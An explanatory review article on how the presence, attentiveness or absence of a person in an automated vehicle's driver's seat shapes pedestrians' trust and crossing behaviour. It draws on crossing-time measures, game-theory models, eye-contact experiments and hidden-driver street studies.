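# How a visible human in an automated vehicle affects pedestrians' trust and behaviour

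## Who may be inside an automated vehicle and what a pedestrian can see

In an automated vehicle, software does the driving. Some automated vehicles carry a trained employee behind the steering wheel, some carry only passengers, and some carry nobody. For about a decade, researchers have asked whether pedestrians cross differently, or feel differently about crossing, when they can see a person in the driver's seat.

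Suppose four cars of the same model approach a crossing without traffic lights, one after another, at the same speed and with the same braking. A woman is driving the first car. The second carries a safety operator, a trained person who watches the automation and can take over; her eyes are on the road and her hands are near the wheel. In the third, a man in the driver's seat is looking at his phone. The fourth car's driver's seat is empty. A pedestrian at the kerb has almost no way to tell the driver from the safety operator, although software is braking the second car. The man with the phone is even harder to interpret, because he may be a distracted driver, which is a good reason to stay on the kerb, or he may be idle in a car that brakes well without him.

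### Visible, actual and believed control

Who is visible in a vehicle, who is driving it and who a pedestrian thinks is driving it are separate matters that are easily confused. Occupancy covers only which people an onlooker can see in the vehicle and which seats they are in. Actual control belongs to the human or software steering and braking at that moment. Believed control is who or what the pedestrian thinks is driving. This belief may be wrong or vague, and a pedestrian who is watching the bumper may not have one. Whether anyone is in the driver's seat influences the belief, as do sensors on the roof, a company's name on the door and recent news. Experiments also have declared control, which is what people are told, by the researcher or a label on the car, about whether a human or software is driving.

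| Situation | In the driver's seat | Who is driving | What a pedestrian would conclude from the seat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | A person | That person | A human is driving |
| Automated vehicle on test | A safety operator | Software, until the operator takes over | A human is driving |
| Robotaxi (automated taxi) with a passenger in the back | Nobody | Software | Software is driving |
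| Two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel | Perhaps a passenger | Software | A human is driving, if a passenger sits on that side |
| Street study with a hidden driver | Apparently nobody | A person disguised as a car seat | Software is driving |

Comparing an ordinary car with an empty robotaxi changes all three factors in the table at once, as well as the driving style, so results on this subject need careful reading. A hidden driver, who drives in a disguise that makes the vehicle look empty, lets researchers change the visible seat and the pedestrian's belief while a human still drives. A fictive driver, who sits in the driver's place but does not drive, does the reverse. Researchers can also change only what pedestrians are told about who or what is driving, which affects belief but leaves the visible seat the same. If pedestrians react to an empty seat, the cause could be the belief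 that software is driving or the absence of a driver who might have nodded to them.

A person in the driver's seat may not be paying attention. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety operator at the wheel, and US crash investigators found that the operator had been looking at her phone.

### Levels of automation and the people around them

SAE International, an association of engineers, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 in a standard called J3016. The boundary that matters to a pedestrian is between Level 2 and Level 3. Up to Level 2, a human is driving even when software steers and brakes, because the human must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, software drives under certain conditions, and a human must be ready to take over on request. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study of crash records,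 describes Level 4 as the highest level in use today, at which the vehicle does all the driving within set limits of place or weather and needs no human driver. It also notes that a human may still supervise such a vehicle during development and testing. The level describes what the system can do, so a Level 4 car with an operator can look the same through the windscreen as a Level 2 car with a driver.

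Companies often call the safety operator a "safety driver", which blurs whether that person is driving. The operator normally sits in the driver's seat and can steer or brake immediately. Some companies have instead used a person to monitor the car from the front passenger seat, without a steering wheel. Tesla did this when it opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. A pedestrian who looked into one of those cars could see an adult in the front passenger seat and nobody in the driver's seat.

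Small automated shuttle buses usually run slowly on fixed routes, and many have no driver's seat. A steward rides in the cabin, helps passengers and can stop the shuttle or steer it with a hand-held controller. The steward may stand anywhere and face any direction, so "driver present" and "driver absent" describe a shuttle less accurately than a car.

Other people involved in the trip work remotely. A remote assistant sits in an operations centre and advises the software when it gets stuck, for instance by confirming that it may pass a parked lorry. A remote driver steers and brakes over a data link. In a letter about the robotaxi company Zoox, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used the two as separate terms, as J3016 defines them. Federal crash records are less exact. Teoh and colleagues found that the records use a single code for both remote driving and remote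 assistance. In their data, every vehicle with that code belonged to Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi business, and every vehicle with the code "none" belonged to Waymo. Since Waymo employs remote assistants too, the codes probably reflect how each company filled in the form. A pedestrian who sees an empty driver's seat can therefore tell that no one in the car is driving it, but not whether someone elsewhere is driving or assisting it.

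### What is on public roads in late 2026

More than 100 Lucid Gravity SUVs, running Nuro's software and intended for Uber's ride-hailing app, had been on test in San Francisco and Houston since January 2026, each with a human supervisor in the driver's seat. Kothari reported in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that the partners announced on 24 November that they had begun tests without a supervisor in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. They plan to open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027. In Houston, operators still sit behind the wheel, according to GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026).

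In California, state permits affect whom a pedestrian can see inside an automated vehicle. Electrek reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles cleared Nuro to test without a safety operator in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, day or night, at up to 45 mph. According to EVMagz, Nuro also obtained separate approvals to carry passengers with an operator at the wheel and to run cars with nobody aboard. Under these terms, a car with an empty driver's seat had no passengers either. That will change when passengers start riding without an operator, and the partners' employees are due to do so next.

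If films showed pedestrians behaving differently in front of these cars after 24 November than before, the missing operator might not be the only cause. The cars now on driverless test have newer hardware and software than those in the earlier phase, so they may also brake differently.

Tesla runs taxis both with and without a human supervisor in the car. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists the San Francisco Bay Area service as having a safety driver. According to a footnote, the software used there requires active supervision and does not make the vehicle autonomous. In J3016 terms, the person at the wheel is therefore the driver. The same list gives Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa the status "Ramping Unsupervised". Fort Worth followed on 2 November, with no safety operator or other supervisor in the car, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) from the Chinese technology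 outlet IT之家.

Tesla removed safety monitors from its Austin robotaxis gradually. It first mixed a few cars without monitors into a fleet that still carried them (Briefly, *Tesla Starts Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors In Austin*). In August 2026, Bonk (2026) judged in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole fleet appeared to be running without them. For months before that, a pedestrian could meet the same Tesla model with or without a person in the front.

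Alphabet's Waymo has by far the longest record of driving with an empty driver's seat. Smart Cities Dive gives the company's own total as 220 million miles by March 2026, and its service area as 11 US cities plus the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calls this mode "rider only", but Teoh and colleagues prefer "driverless operation" because in many cases the car had no rider either. Waymo has also tested cars with operators at the wheel, so a pedestrian can't tell from the company's name on a car who or what is driving. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go began carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel in August 2022, in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing.

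These vehicles all have a driver's seat, which can be full or empty. Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a robotaxi with no driver's seat, steering wheel or pedals. It can travel in either direction and carries four people on seats that face inwards. A pedestrian in front of it would see the faces of the passengers at the far end and the backs of those at the near end.

US vehicle standards were written for vehicles with drivers, so Zoox needed an exemption before it could charge for rides. NHTSA (2026) granted it from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. The exemption waives parts of eight standards, including those for windscreen wipers, lamps, rear visibility and brakes. NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, gives the limit as 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, and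 all its remote operators must work in the United States, according to Carrier Management (2026). Zoox planned to start charging in Las Vegas in August but, as Quartz (2026) noted, still needed state permits in California.

The exemption covers equipment. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) cites the agency's acknowledgement that it has no performance requirements for a driving system that replaces a human. The agency checks, for example, that the vehicle stops as well as one with a brake pedal, but it has no standard for how the software should respond to a person at a kerb. It has begun a three-year project to develop the first performance standards and is updating its guidance to developers, including on remote assistance. It also plans to rewrite the equipment standards, which may make individual exemptions unnecessary. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate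 without steering wheels* (2026) reported that a proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement for robotaxis was still pending at the end of July.

Tesla sought no exemption for its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. On 3 September it sent dozens of them onto the streets of Austin, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). The Cybercab is the most awkward case for a pedestrian because its two seats are side by side, so a passenger on the left sits where an American driver would and unintentionally becomes a fictive driver. That passenger may wave a pedestrian across, but the wave does not make the car brake.

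### What researchers measure

Studies of pedestrians record what people do, what they say, or both. The main behavioural measure is the crossing decision, which is whether a person crosses in front of an approaching vehicle or waits. On a street the person physically steps out, while in a laboratory they may take a step in virtual reality or press a button in front of a video, with no risk of being hit.

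The time gap is the time available to cross before the next vehicle arrives. Time to start crossing is the delay before the pedestrian steps off the kerb. The safety margin is the time between the pedestrian clearing the vehicle's path and the vehicle reaching that point. Suppose one car passes a waiting pedestrian at second 0 and the next will arrive at second 6. The pedestrian steps off after 0.8 seconds and crosses the 3.5-metre lane at 1.4 metres per second. The walk takes 2.5 seconds, so she is clear at 3.3 seconds, with a safety margin of 2.7 seconds.

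```
Seconds                 0     0.8                 3.3                   6.0
                        |-----|-------------------|---------------------|
Time gap                |===============================================|
Time to start crossing  |=====|
Walking time                  |===================|
Safety margin                                     |=====================|
Looking time            |===|          |==|
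```

In this simple case:

safety margin = time gap − time to start crossing − walking time

If an empty driver's seat makes the pedestrian hesitate one second longer, but she still takes the same gap and walks at the same pace, her margin shrinks from 2.7 seconds to 1.7. The car is closer when she crosses, even though the longer wait looks cautious. She can regain half a second by walking at 1.75 metres per second, or avoid the problem by letting the car pass first. The time she takes to start crossing therefore means little unless we also know whether she crossed before the car and with what margin.

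Studies differ in two ways that can make their results hard to compare. Some start timing when the previous car has passed, others when the vehicle comes into view or begins to brake. They also use different arrival times to calculate the margin. A vehicle that yields arrives later or never, so a margin based on its actual arrival depends as much on the braking as on the pedestrian. Some researchers instead use the arrival time expected if the vehicle had kept its speed.

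Looking time is how long a person looks at the vehicle, or at one part of it such as the windscreen. Researchers measure it with eye-tracking glasses or, less precisely, from head turns on video. The glances can occur at any point on the timeline, including before second 0. A long look at the driver's seat could mean that the pedestrian needs information from it, or that they find an empty seat odd.

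The other measures come from questionnaires. Perceived risk is how dangerous a person judges a crossing to be, usually on a numbered scale. Perceived behavioural control is how capable people feel of crossing successfully, and does not refer to control of the vehicle. The term comes from the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological model that predicts people's actions from their intentions. Someone can rate a crossing as risky and still feel capable of it, for example because they can run.

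Trust here means willingness to rely on the vehicle, or on the person in it, when a mistake could cause injury. To measure it with a trust scale, researchers ask people how far they agree with statements such as "I could rely on this car to stop", and average the answers. With an operator on board, a high score may reflect trust in the software, in the human who could overrule it, or in the company that put both on the road. Researchers cannot separate these if the statements mention only "the vehicle". A high score alone also does not establish overtrust, which is relying on a vehicle more than its real behaviour warrants. Researchers also need to know what the pedestrian did and how reliably the vehicle would have stopped.

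## What a visible driver could do for a pedestrian, and how often pedestrians use it

A pedestrian might care about the person in the driver's seat because that person can nod or wave, can brake, can feel embarrassed about not stopping, and makes the car look like any other car. Each reason implies a different prediction about how pedestrians will behave when the seat is empty or the person in it is looking at a phone. Most of the evidence on how much pedestrians rely on drivers comes from ordinary traffic, where a human is driving every car.

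### Four accounts of the person in the seat

On the signal account, the driver gives the pedestrian information. A glance suggests that the driver has seen her, and a nod or wave invites her to cross. An empty seat removes those cues, so she should hesitate longer, but only where she could have seen a driver. At night, or when the car is 50 metres away, the empty seat should make no difference. Someone in the driver's seat who is absorbed in a phone doesn't invite her to cross either, and his bowed head may warn her that he hasn't seen her.

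On the back-up account, the human matters because they can brake if the software does not. This applies only to pedestrians who know or suspect that the car is automated. They should be most at ease with an attentive operator, less so with a distracted one, who might still look up in time, and least at ease with an empty seat.

The social account is based on pedestrians' ability to influence drivers. A stare can shame a driver into stopping, and stepping out too boldly can make one angry. Software feels neither shame nor anger, so when nobody is in the driver's seat, pedestrians lose a way to persuade the vehicle to stop. They also lose a reason for restraint, since there may be no one on board to offend.

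On the ordinary-car account, a person in the driver's seat only shows that the car is the usual kind, which pedestrians have dealt with all their lives. An empty seat shows that the car is automated, so pedestrians react according to what they think of automated vehicles. Someone who expects them always to stop will be bolder, while someone who has just read about a crash will wait. If the person in the seat is distracted, the car looks like an ordinary car that is being driven badly.

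| Account | Empty seat | Distracted person in the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | More hesitation at close range, no change at a distance or at night | Much like an empty seat, or worse if the bowed head counts as a warning |
| Back-up | More caution, especially among people who doubt the software | Between an attentive person and an empty seat |
| Social being | Stares and waves lose their force, and so does the fear of annoying someone | Stares fail until the person looks up |
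| Ordinary car | Bolder or more cautious, depending on beliefs about automated vehicles | More caution than with an attentive person, perhaps more than with an empty seat |

All four accounts may be partly true, and a pedestrian may switch between them from one car to the next. Comparing an attentive driver with an empty seat does little to separate them, because three of the accounts allow for more caution at the empty seat and the social account allows for either more or less. Comparing a distracted person with an empty seat is more informative, because if pedestrians are warier of the distracted person, they can't be thinking of that person as a back-up.

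### The operator as a back-up

A little arithmetic shows why. Let *r* be the probability that the automation stops for the pedestrian, and *a* the probability that the human catches a failure in time. The vehicle stops if the automation works, or if it fails and the human steps in:

P(stop) = r + (1 − r)a

The next table is based on invented numbers. In it, the automation stops in 98 of 100 encounters, an attentive operator catches 80% of its failures and a distracted one catches 20%. The last column is for a pedestrian who mistakes the operator for the driver. She ignores the automation and estimates that an attentive driver stops 97% of the time and a distracted one 70%.

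| In the driver's seat | a | Car stops, if the person is a back-up | Failures to stop per 1,000 encounters | Car stops, if the pedestrian thinks the person is driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive person | 0.8 | 99.6% | 4 | 97% |
| Distracted person | 0.2 | 98.4% | 16 | 70% |
| Nobody | 0 | 98.0% | 20 | Does not apply |

A distracted person who is only a back-up leaves the car at least as likely to stop as an empty one, because the term (1 − r)a cannot fall below zero. The formula leaves out operators who make things worse, for instance by pressing the wrong pedal. If a pedestrian thinks he is driving, seeing the phone lowers her estimate of the chance that the car will stop from 97% to 70%. If she trusts the software, that is far below her estimate for an empty car, so she would wait for a car that was going to stop, and would have felt safer if it had been empty.

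Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues warned in *Ghost Driver* (2016), a street study with a hidden driver, that pedestrians could wrongly assume a person in the driver's seat of an automated car was operating it. They said this would be a concern if the person was eating, reading or putting on make-up.

How much an operator adds also depends on *r*, how often the automation stops on its own. If it stops only 80% of the time, an attentive operator raises the vehicle's total chance of stopping to 96%, a gain of 16 percentage points. If it stops 99.99% of the time, the same operator adds less than a hundredth of a point. A pedestrian's behaviour depends on what she believes these values to be, so people who distrust the software should react strongly to the operator's presence, and people who think it nearly perfect should hardly react.

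In practice, *a* may fall as *r* rises, because someone who almost never has to intervene tends to stop watching. *Instrument for the assessment of road user automated vehicle acceptance* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies that link drivers' failure to monitor automation with overtrust in it. A pedestrian who sees an adult sitting upright behind the wheel may therefore overestimate what that person can do as a back-up.

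### Crossing as a game of chicken

The best-known prediction about pedestrians and automated vehicles is that people will walk out in front of the vehicles because the vehicles are so careful. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, derived it from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crossing, the pedestrian and the driver both want to go first, and both would rather give way than collide, but the pedestrian has much more to lose in a collision.

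The payoffs below are again invented. The pedestrian's payoff comes first in each cell and the car's second. One unit is roughly the value of going first.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | +1, −1 | −100, −20 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |

Let *p* be the probability the pedestrian assigns to the car yielding. Her expected payoff is p − 100(1 − p) if she goes and −(1 − p) if she waits, so going is better when *p* is above 0.99.

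According to Millard-Ball, most pedestrians give way to human drivers even where they have priority, because they judge the chance that the driver is drunk or inattentive too high to risk. In the table's terms, their *p* is below 0.99. An automated vehicle is never drunk or inattentive, and its developers program it to follow the law. Once pedestrians know this, *p* rises above the threshold and they cross. The car then does best by yielding, since −1 is better than −20, so it loses the game every time. In his own summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball remarks that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who will never swerve, which a risk-averse car cannot do. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models the encounter as a sequence of moves, so that the car and the pedestrian can respond to each other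 as they approach.

Millard-Ball expects that automated vehicles would be slow in dense city centres, that some trips would shift to walking and cycling, and that planners would have to choose between designing streets for pedestrians and fencing pedestrians off the road. Hulse (2023), in *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, points out that a car that always yields would be a poor means of transport, so developers cannot program cars to do so. She connects the prediction with risk compensation, the disputed theory that people offset a gain in safety by taking more risks.

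The prediction depends on the car having room to brake and on pedestrians being able to tell which cars are automated. At 30 mph, a car that slows by 6 metres per second every second needs about 15 metres to stop once its brakes are on, however good its software. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's own caveat that pedestrians may wait while human and automated drivers share the road, because they can't be sure which is which. A safety operator adds to this uncertainty by making an automated car look like an ordinary one.

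The remaining condition is that pedestrians must believe that an automated vehicle is more likely to stop than a human driver. If an empty seat makes them think it is less likely to stop, the same game gives the opposite prediction. The pedestrian in the back-up example thinks that an empty car stops 98% of the time. Her threshold for crossing is 99%, so she waits for the empty car and for the one with a distracted operator (98.4%), but crosses in front of the one with an attentive operator (99.6%). Another pedestrian with the same payoffs, who thinks that empty cars stop 99.9% of the time and human drivers 97%, crosses only when the seat is empty, as Millard-Ball expects. Researchers therefore cannot tell from game theory alone whether empty seats make people bolder, and have to find out what pedestrians believe.

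The evidence so far is mixed on whether pedestrians take more risks around automated vehicles. In Hulse's survey of 267 people, respondents did not see pedestrians as less vulnerable around automated vehicles, and the people she watched around automated pods in London did not take undue risks. But Nordhoff and colleagues list studies in which pedestrians deliberately stepped in front of an automated vehicle to test it, said they intended to bully such vehicles, or accepted shorter gaps than with conventional ones. Exploiting a cautious car is reasonable as long as it does stop. The interview study *Examining pedestrians’ trust in automated vehicles based on attributes of trust* gives the belief that automated vehicles will always stop as an example of overtrust.

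### Trust in the human and trust in the machine

Some people are uneasy about an empty driver's seat but also pleased that no human is driving. Rothenbücher and colleagues heard both views when they interviewed 30 people who had just encountered their apparently driverless car. One participant thought the crossing had been riskier than it seemed, because nobody was behind the wheel, but added that "there are no human errors, there are just car sensors".

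The researchers suggest that this only looks contradictory, and call it a dualistic concept of trust. One part comes from what the pedestrian sees at that moment, such as an empty seat. The other comes from what she understands about automated vehicles in general, such as their ability to avoid human error. In the back-up formula, the unease is about *a*, which is zero when nobody is there, and the confidence is about *r*. A person can think, without contradiction, that the software rarely fails and that nothing will help if it does.

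On a trust scale that combines the two, someone with both feelings may score the same as someone with neither. Nordhoff and colleagues describe a survey by Pammer and colleagues that asked about different kinds of trust separately. Cyclists and motorcyclists trusted human drivers more in general, but trusted automated vehicles more to prioritise the rider's safety. They may have doubted how well the software worked, but not the priorities its developers had set. Pedestrians may answer differently, since they spend less time among moving cars.

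The interviews in *Ghost Driver* also give some support to the social account. When the car crept forward as people were about to cross, one participant was annoyed, but said that a human driver would have provoked "a really negative reaction". The researchers found that most people were forgiving, as though the car was still learning. However, they interviewed people on a university campus in Silicon Valley, and those who agreed to talk may have liked the car more than those who walked on. People may also become less patient once automated cars are no longer a novelty.

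### How often people signal in ordinary traffic

Road authorities in California, Arizona and Alberta have advised pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers before crossing. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today’s traffic*, measured how often road users signal to each other. In late 2017 they observed six places without traffic lights, on roads with a 50 km/h limit, in Leeds, Athens and Munich. One observer watched a pedestrian while another watched the driver of an approaching car. They recorded 701 interactions, in which the pedestrian and the vehicle approached the same space at about the same time.

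Two drivers flashed their lights and none sounded a horn. About 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture, as did about 4% of drivers in the roughly two-thirds of interactions for which the observers had data on the driver's hands. Drivers communicated much more by whether they slowed down. At a zebra crossing in Munich, where pedestrians had priority, 73% of drivers slowed for the pedestrian and 55% stopped. At a spot in the same city where people crossed the road without a marked crossing, none of the 25 drivers slowed or stopped.

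These figures cover gestures and give little information about eye contact. Lee and colleagues planned to record clear eye contact but dropped the category after a trial run because observers could not be certain when it happened. They found that 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle, but those pedestrians may have been looking at the driver, the bonnet or the wheels.

Pedestrians' own accounts only partly matched what the observers saw. The team questioned 144 pedestrians just after they had crossed. In Leeds and Athens, about half said they had used no information from the driver, and people mentioned the car's speed, distance and braking more often. But 27% said the driver had made eye contact with them, and the same share said they had used eye contact to show that they wanted to cross. The Munich sample of 14 people was too small to show whether that city differs.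 Answers like these also miss any cue that pedestrians used without noticing.

Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, reached a similar result from video of busy traffic. About 4% of pedestrians gestured at drivers, and no driver gestured back. They concluded that eye contact does not play a major role and that the vehicle's movement matters more. In a passage that Hulse quotes, they add that pedestrians "appear to consider the car as an entity" and do not separate it from its driver. If so, a pedestrian who waves at a car may not have seen anyone in it, and people may keep waving at empty cars.

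Signals are more common where cars move slowly and nobody has clear priority. According to Hulse, Uttley and colleagues observed pedestrians using hand gestures in 17% of interactions in a station car park in Leeds. de Winter and Dodou (2022), in *External human–machine interfaces*, report that pedestrians in the same study looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. Robotaxis pick people up and drop them off in places like this on every trip, so the low figures from 50 km/h roads may understate how often their passengers and passers-by would look for a driver.

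### How close a car must be before the driver is visible

Pedestrians can get information from a driver's face only if they can see it. For *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) photographed a parked Lincoln from a pedestrian's eye level, at six distances from 5 to 30 metres and in nine lighting conditions, including glare, tree shadow and night. In some pictures the driver looked ahead, in some he looked at the camera, and in others the driver's seat was empty. In each of two online experiments, 180 participants judged either whether there was a driver or where the driver was looking.

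| | Is there a driver? | Where is the driver looking? |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't see", all distances together | 71% | 87% |
| "I can't see", at selected distances | About 60% at 10 m, 90% at 25 m | 60% at 5 m, 91% at 15 m |
| Correct, among those who gave an answer | 80% | 60% |

Guessing between two options would give 50% correct, so even people who thought they could see the driver's gaze were often wrong. An empty seat was also hard to detect. Beyond 5 metres, people asked whether anyone was there most often answered "I can't see".

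At 20 mph, a car 30 metres away arrives in about 3.3 seconds. The pedestrian in the previous section's timeline needed all of that time to step off the kerb and clear one lane, so she would have no margin if she waited until she could make out the driver. AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that people normally decide from the vehicle's motion alone, and that an automated car can largely take part in these encounters without pedestrians noticing that the driver's seat is empty.

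That conclusion is sound for cars that keep their speed but less certain for cars that yield. When a car slows to a crawl and stops 5 metres away, the driver may be visible for several seconds, just when the pedestrian may be deciding whether it is safe to cross. The experiment also used still photographs on a screen, which can't show a head turning. It shows that the driver can't be the main cue at a distance, but not how much the driver matters in the last few metres.

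It also found that people overestimate how well they can see drivers through a windscreen. Before the test, 66% said that they try to make eye contact with drivers at crossings without lights, and 79% believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen well enough to do so. After twelve photographs, only 53% still believed it. AlAdawy and colleagues suggest that pedestrians explain their decisions after the fact: they look towards the car, it slows down, and they conclude that the driver made eye contact. When people say in surveys that they would miss eye contact with a driver, they may therefore be describing a habit of looking at windscreens more than a source of information.

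### When a driver's eye contact makes people feel safer

The best evidence that eye contact matters comes from an experiment that varied its timing. Earlier studies often compared a driver looking at the pedestrian with one reading a newspaper, so the newspaper might have caused the difference. In *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety*, Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2022) kept the driver attentive throughout and changed only when he turned his head towards the pedestrian. Online, 1,835 people from 64 countries watched 13 computer-generated videos of a small car approaching at 13 km/h and held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross.

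When the driver turned to look just as the car began to brake, 50% of participants were holding the key by the time it stopped, compared with 31% when he had not yet looked. Participants responded to changes in his gaze as well as to the gaze itself. They felt less safe during braking if he had been looking from the start than if he turned his head as the braking began. They also felt less safe if he looked away when the car stopped than if he had never looked at all.

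The car's motion still had a larger effect than eye contact. Eye contact made little difference while the car was far away or when it did not slow down, and most people let go of the key as soon as the car drove off, even if the driver was still looking at them. According to De Winter and Dodou, eye contact has a strong effect specifically while the car is slowing down or waiting. Judging by the windscreen photographs, this is also when eye contact is most feasible.

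The key press measured how safe participants felt from moment to moment, and nobody had to cross. The researchers told participants that some drivers would make eye contact and asked after each video whether the driver had done so, so participants were probably watching the driver more closely than they would on a street. The researchers also chose a low speed because they expected explicit signals to matter more at low speeds. The rise from 31% to 50% is therefore better evidence that eye contact can reassure people than of how much it reassures them in traffic.

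Eye-tracking evidence gives the case some further support. In another study that de Winter and Dodou describe, 36 people wore an eye-tracker while walking around a parking garage, and they often glanced at drivers. They also looked at wheels and the backs of cars, apparently using whatever helped them predict what would happen next.

Pedestrians already cross without trouble when they can't see a driver's eyes, such as at night, in glare, or when the driver is behind tinted glass or wearing sunglasses. Rothenbücher and colleagues use this experience to explain why the people in their study coped so smoothly with an apparently empty car. Eye contact is therefore not necessary for crossing, but it may still be useful, because people who can't see a driver may compensate by waiting for a longer gap or for the car to stop completely. If they do, an empty seat would delay them slightly, and a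 study that recorded only whether they crossed would not detect the delay.

Eye contact can also mislead. De Winter and Dodou cite an analysis of 56 European intersection crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by thinking that the driver had seen them. A face turned towards a pedestrian is weak evidence of a driver's attention, and weaker still when the person in the driver's seat is not driving.

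### What a pedestrian's stare does to a driver

Looking at a driver may help even if the pedestrian can't see the driver, because the driver can see her. Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier (2015) tested this on 2,560 drivers at four pedestrian crossings. They found that 67.7% of drivers stopped when the person waiting to cross stared at them, compared with 55.1% when the person did not. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings*, the researchers thought drivers might take the stare as a wordless order to stop, or that a moment of contact might make them friendlier. Ren, Jiang and Wang (2016), in *Analysis of the Influence of Pedestrians' eye Contact on Drivers' Comfort Boundary*, also found that drivers changed their speed when someone at the roadside looked at them instead of over the car.

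These experiments support the social account more directly than the gesture counts do, and they measure what drivers did. They also help reconcile the other findings. Looking at the car may make it more likely to stop, as pedestrians believe, even though they may be mistaken in thinking they saw the driver look back.

A pedestrian's stare cannot pressure an automated vehicle into yielding. Rothenbücher and colleagues say that we do not need to give robots "the look". Whether the vehicle yields depends on its software, which does not respond to a pedestrian's gaze unless the developers have designed it to treat gaze as a sign that she wants to cross. If there is a safety operator, the pedestrian can stare at a person who may well feel the pressure but is not driving. The operator could respond by braking, and the stare would then have worked through the operator rather than the software.

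## Street studies with a hidden driver

In the winter of 2015, California still required a human operator in the driver's seat of every automated test vehicle, and pedestrians could have mistaken that operator for the driver. For their street study at Stanford University that winter, Rothenbücher and colleagues therefore used an ordinary car and disguised its driver as the driver's seat. They and other teams have since used the same method in Mexico, the Netherlands, Britain and elsewhere in the United States. The results seem to conflict. In some studies people cross in front of an apparently empty car much as usual, while in others their behaviour changes, at least in how long they look.

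### Making a driven car look empty

The idea for the disguise came from a YouTube prank about an invisible driver at a drive-through. The researchers bent wire mesh into the shape of a car seat, stiffened it with papier-mâché and pulled a normal seat cover over it. They used only thin black fabric around the driver's head so that he could see through it. He wore black clothes and gloves, put his arms through two openings and held the bottom of the steering wheel, where people outside could not see his hands.

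The team made a Volkswagen e-Golf look automated by fixing a lidar (a laser scanner) and cameras to the roof, radar units to the front, and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car" to the bonnet and doors. *Embodied Design Improvisation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sirkin, Baltodano and colleagues, 2016), a book chapter by the same group, explains that the sensors were only for show. The driver practised the course without the costume, then wore it in a quiet waiting area, and finally wore it on the course when no pedestrians were about.

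It was hard to get the car to the crossing at the same moment as a pedestrian. The car waited in a car park, barely visible from the pavement. A coordinator watched for people approaching and radioed the driver their direction, speed and distance, and whether they were alone. The driver then set off to arrive just as the pedestrian was about to step out.

The researchers also suggest a simpler method, in which the driver practises until the run always takes the same time. Someone then marks the pavement at the point from which a pedestrian would take that long to walk to the crossing, and the driver sets off when a pedestrian passes the mark. If the drive takes 8 seconds and people walk at 1.4 metres per second, the mark goes 8 × 1.4 = 11.2 metres before the crossing. This method doesn't control when the pedestrian looks up. At Stanford, some people watched the car approach while others were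 absorbed in their phones, and this strongly affected how long they deliberated.

Four cameras recorded the encounters: one beside the rear-view mirror, two on the roof and one across the street. Interviewers then approached people who had encountered the car and first asked them to describe the experience and anything they had observed about the car. They asked only later whether the car had been moving on its own and whether people could tell that it had no driver. Asking that last question earlier would have told people that the car had no driver.

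Pedestrians must not know about the test beforehand. According to The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public’s Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles*, a Cornell Tech team that used the disguise in several cities found that people who had heard about a test expected something special, which distorted the results.

The seat costume is the most common disguise. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) lists others, including tinted windscreens, mirror film, dummy steering wheels and cars controlled from the passenger seat. Rothenbücher and colleagues also proposed using a right-hand-drive car, with the disguised driver on the right and a passenger on the left. On an American street, the passenger would appear to be the driver.

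In all these versions a human decides when to brake, so the studies test reactions to an empty seat, not to software. The Stanford team knew of no industry standard for how automated cars should drive and did not try to imitate one. They wanted people to notice the car, so they trained the driver to accelerate safely but conspicuously.

### The Stanford encounters

The team filmed 67 people over three days. Of these, 49 were crossing the exit of a car park, where pedestrians have priority and cars must stop. The other 18 were at a traffic circle, where the team mainly watched cyclists, who rode by too fast to interview. The findings about crossing on foot therefore come from the 49 people at the car park.

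Of the 30 people interviewed, 24 had noticed that there was no driver, 4 were unsure and 2 had not noticed. Twenty-six thought the car was driving itself, so at least two of them must have believed this without being sure that the seat was empty, perhaps because they had read the stickers. Of the other four, two didn't know how the car was moving and two suspected remote control.

The researchers thought that crossing looked normal, judging by the paths people took. Only two people clearly avoided the car by walking around it. Sirkin and colleagues place both at the car park exit, so 2 of 49 at the exit is more informative than 2 of 67 overall.

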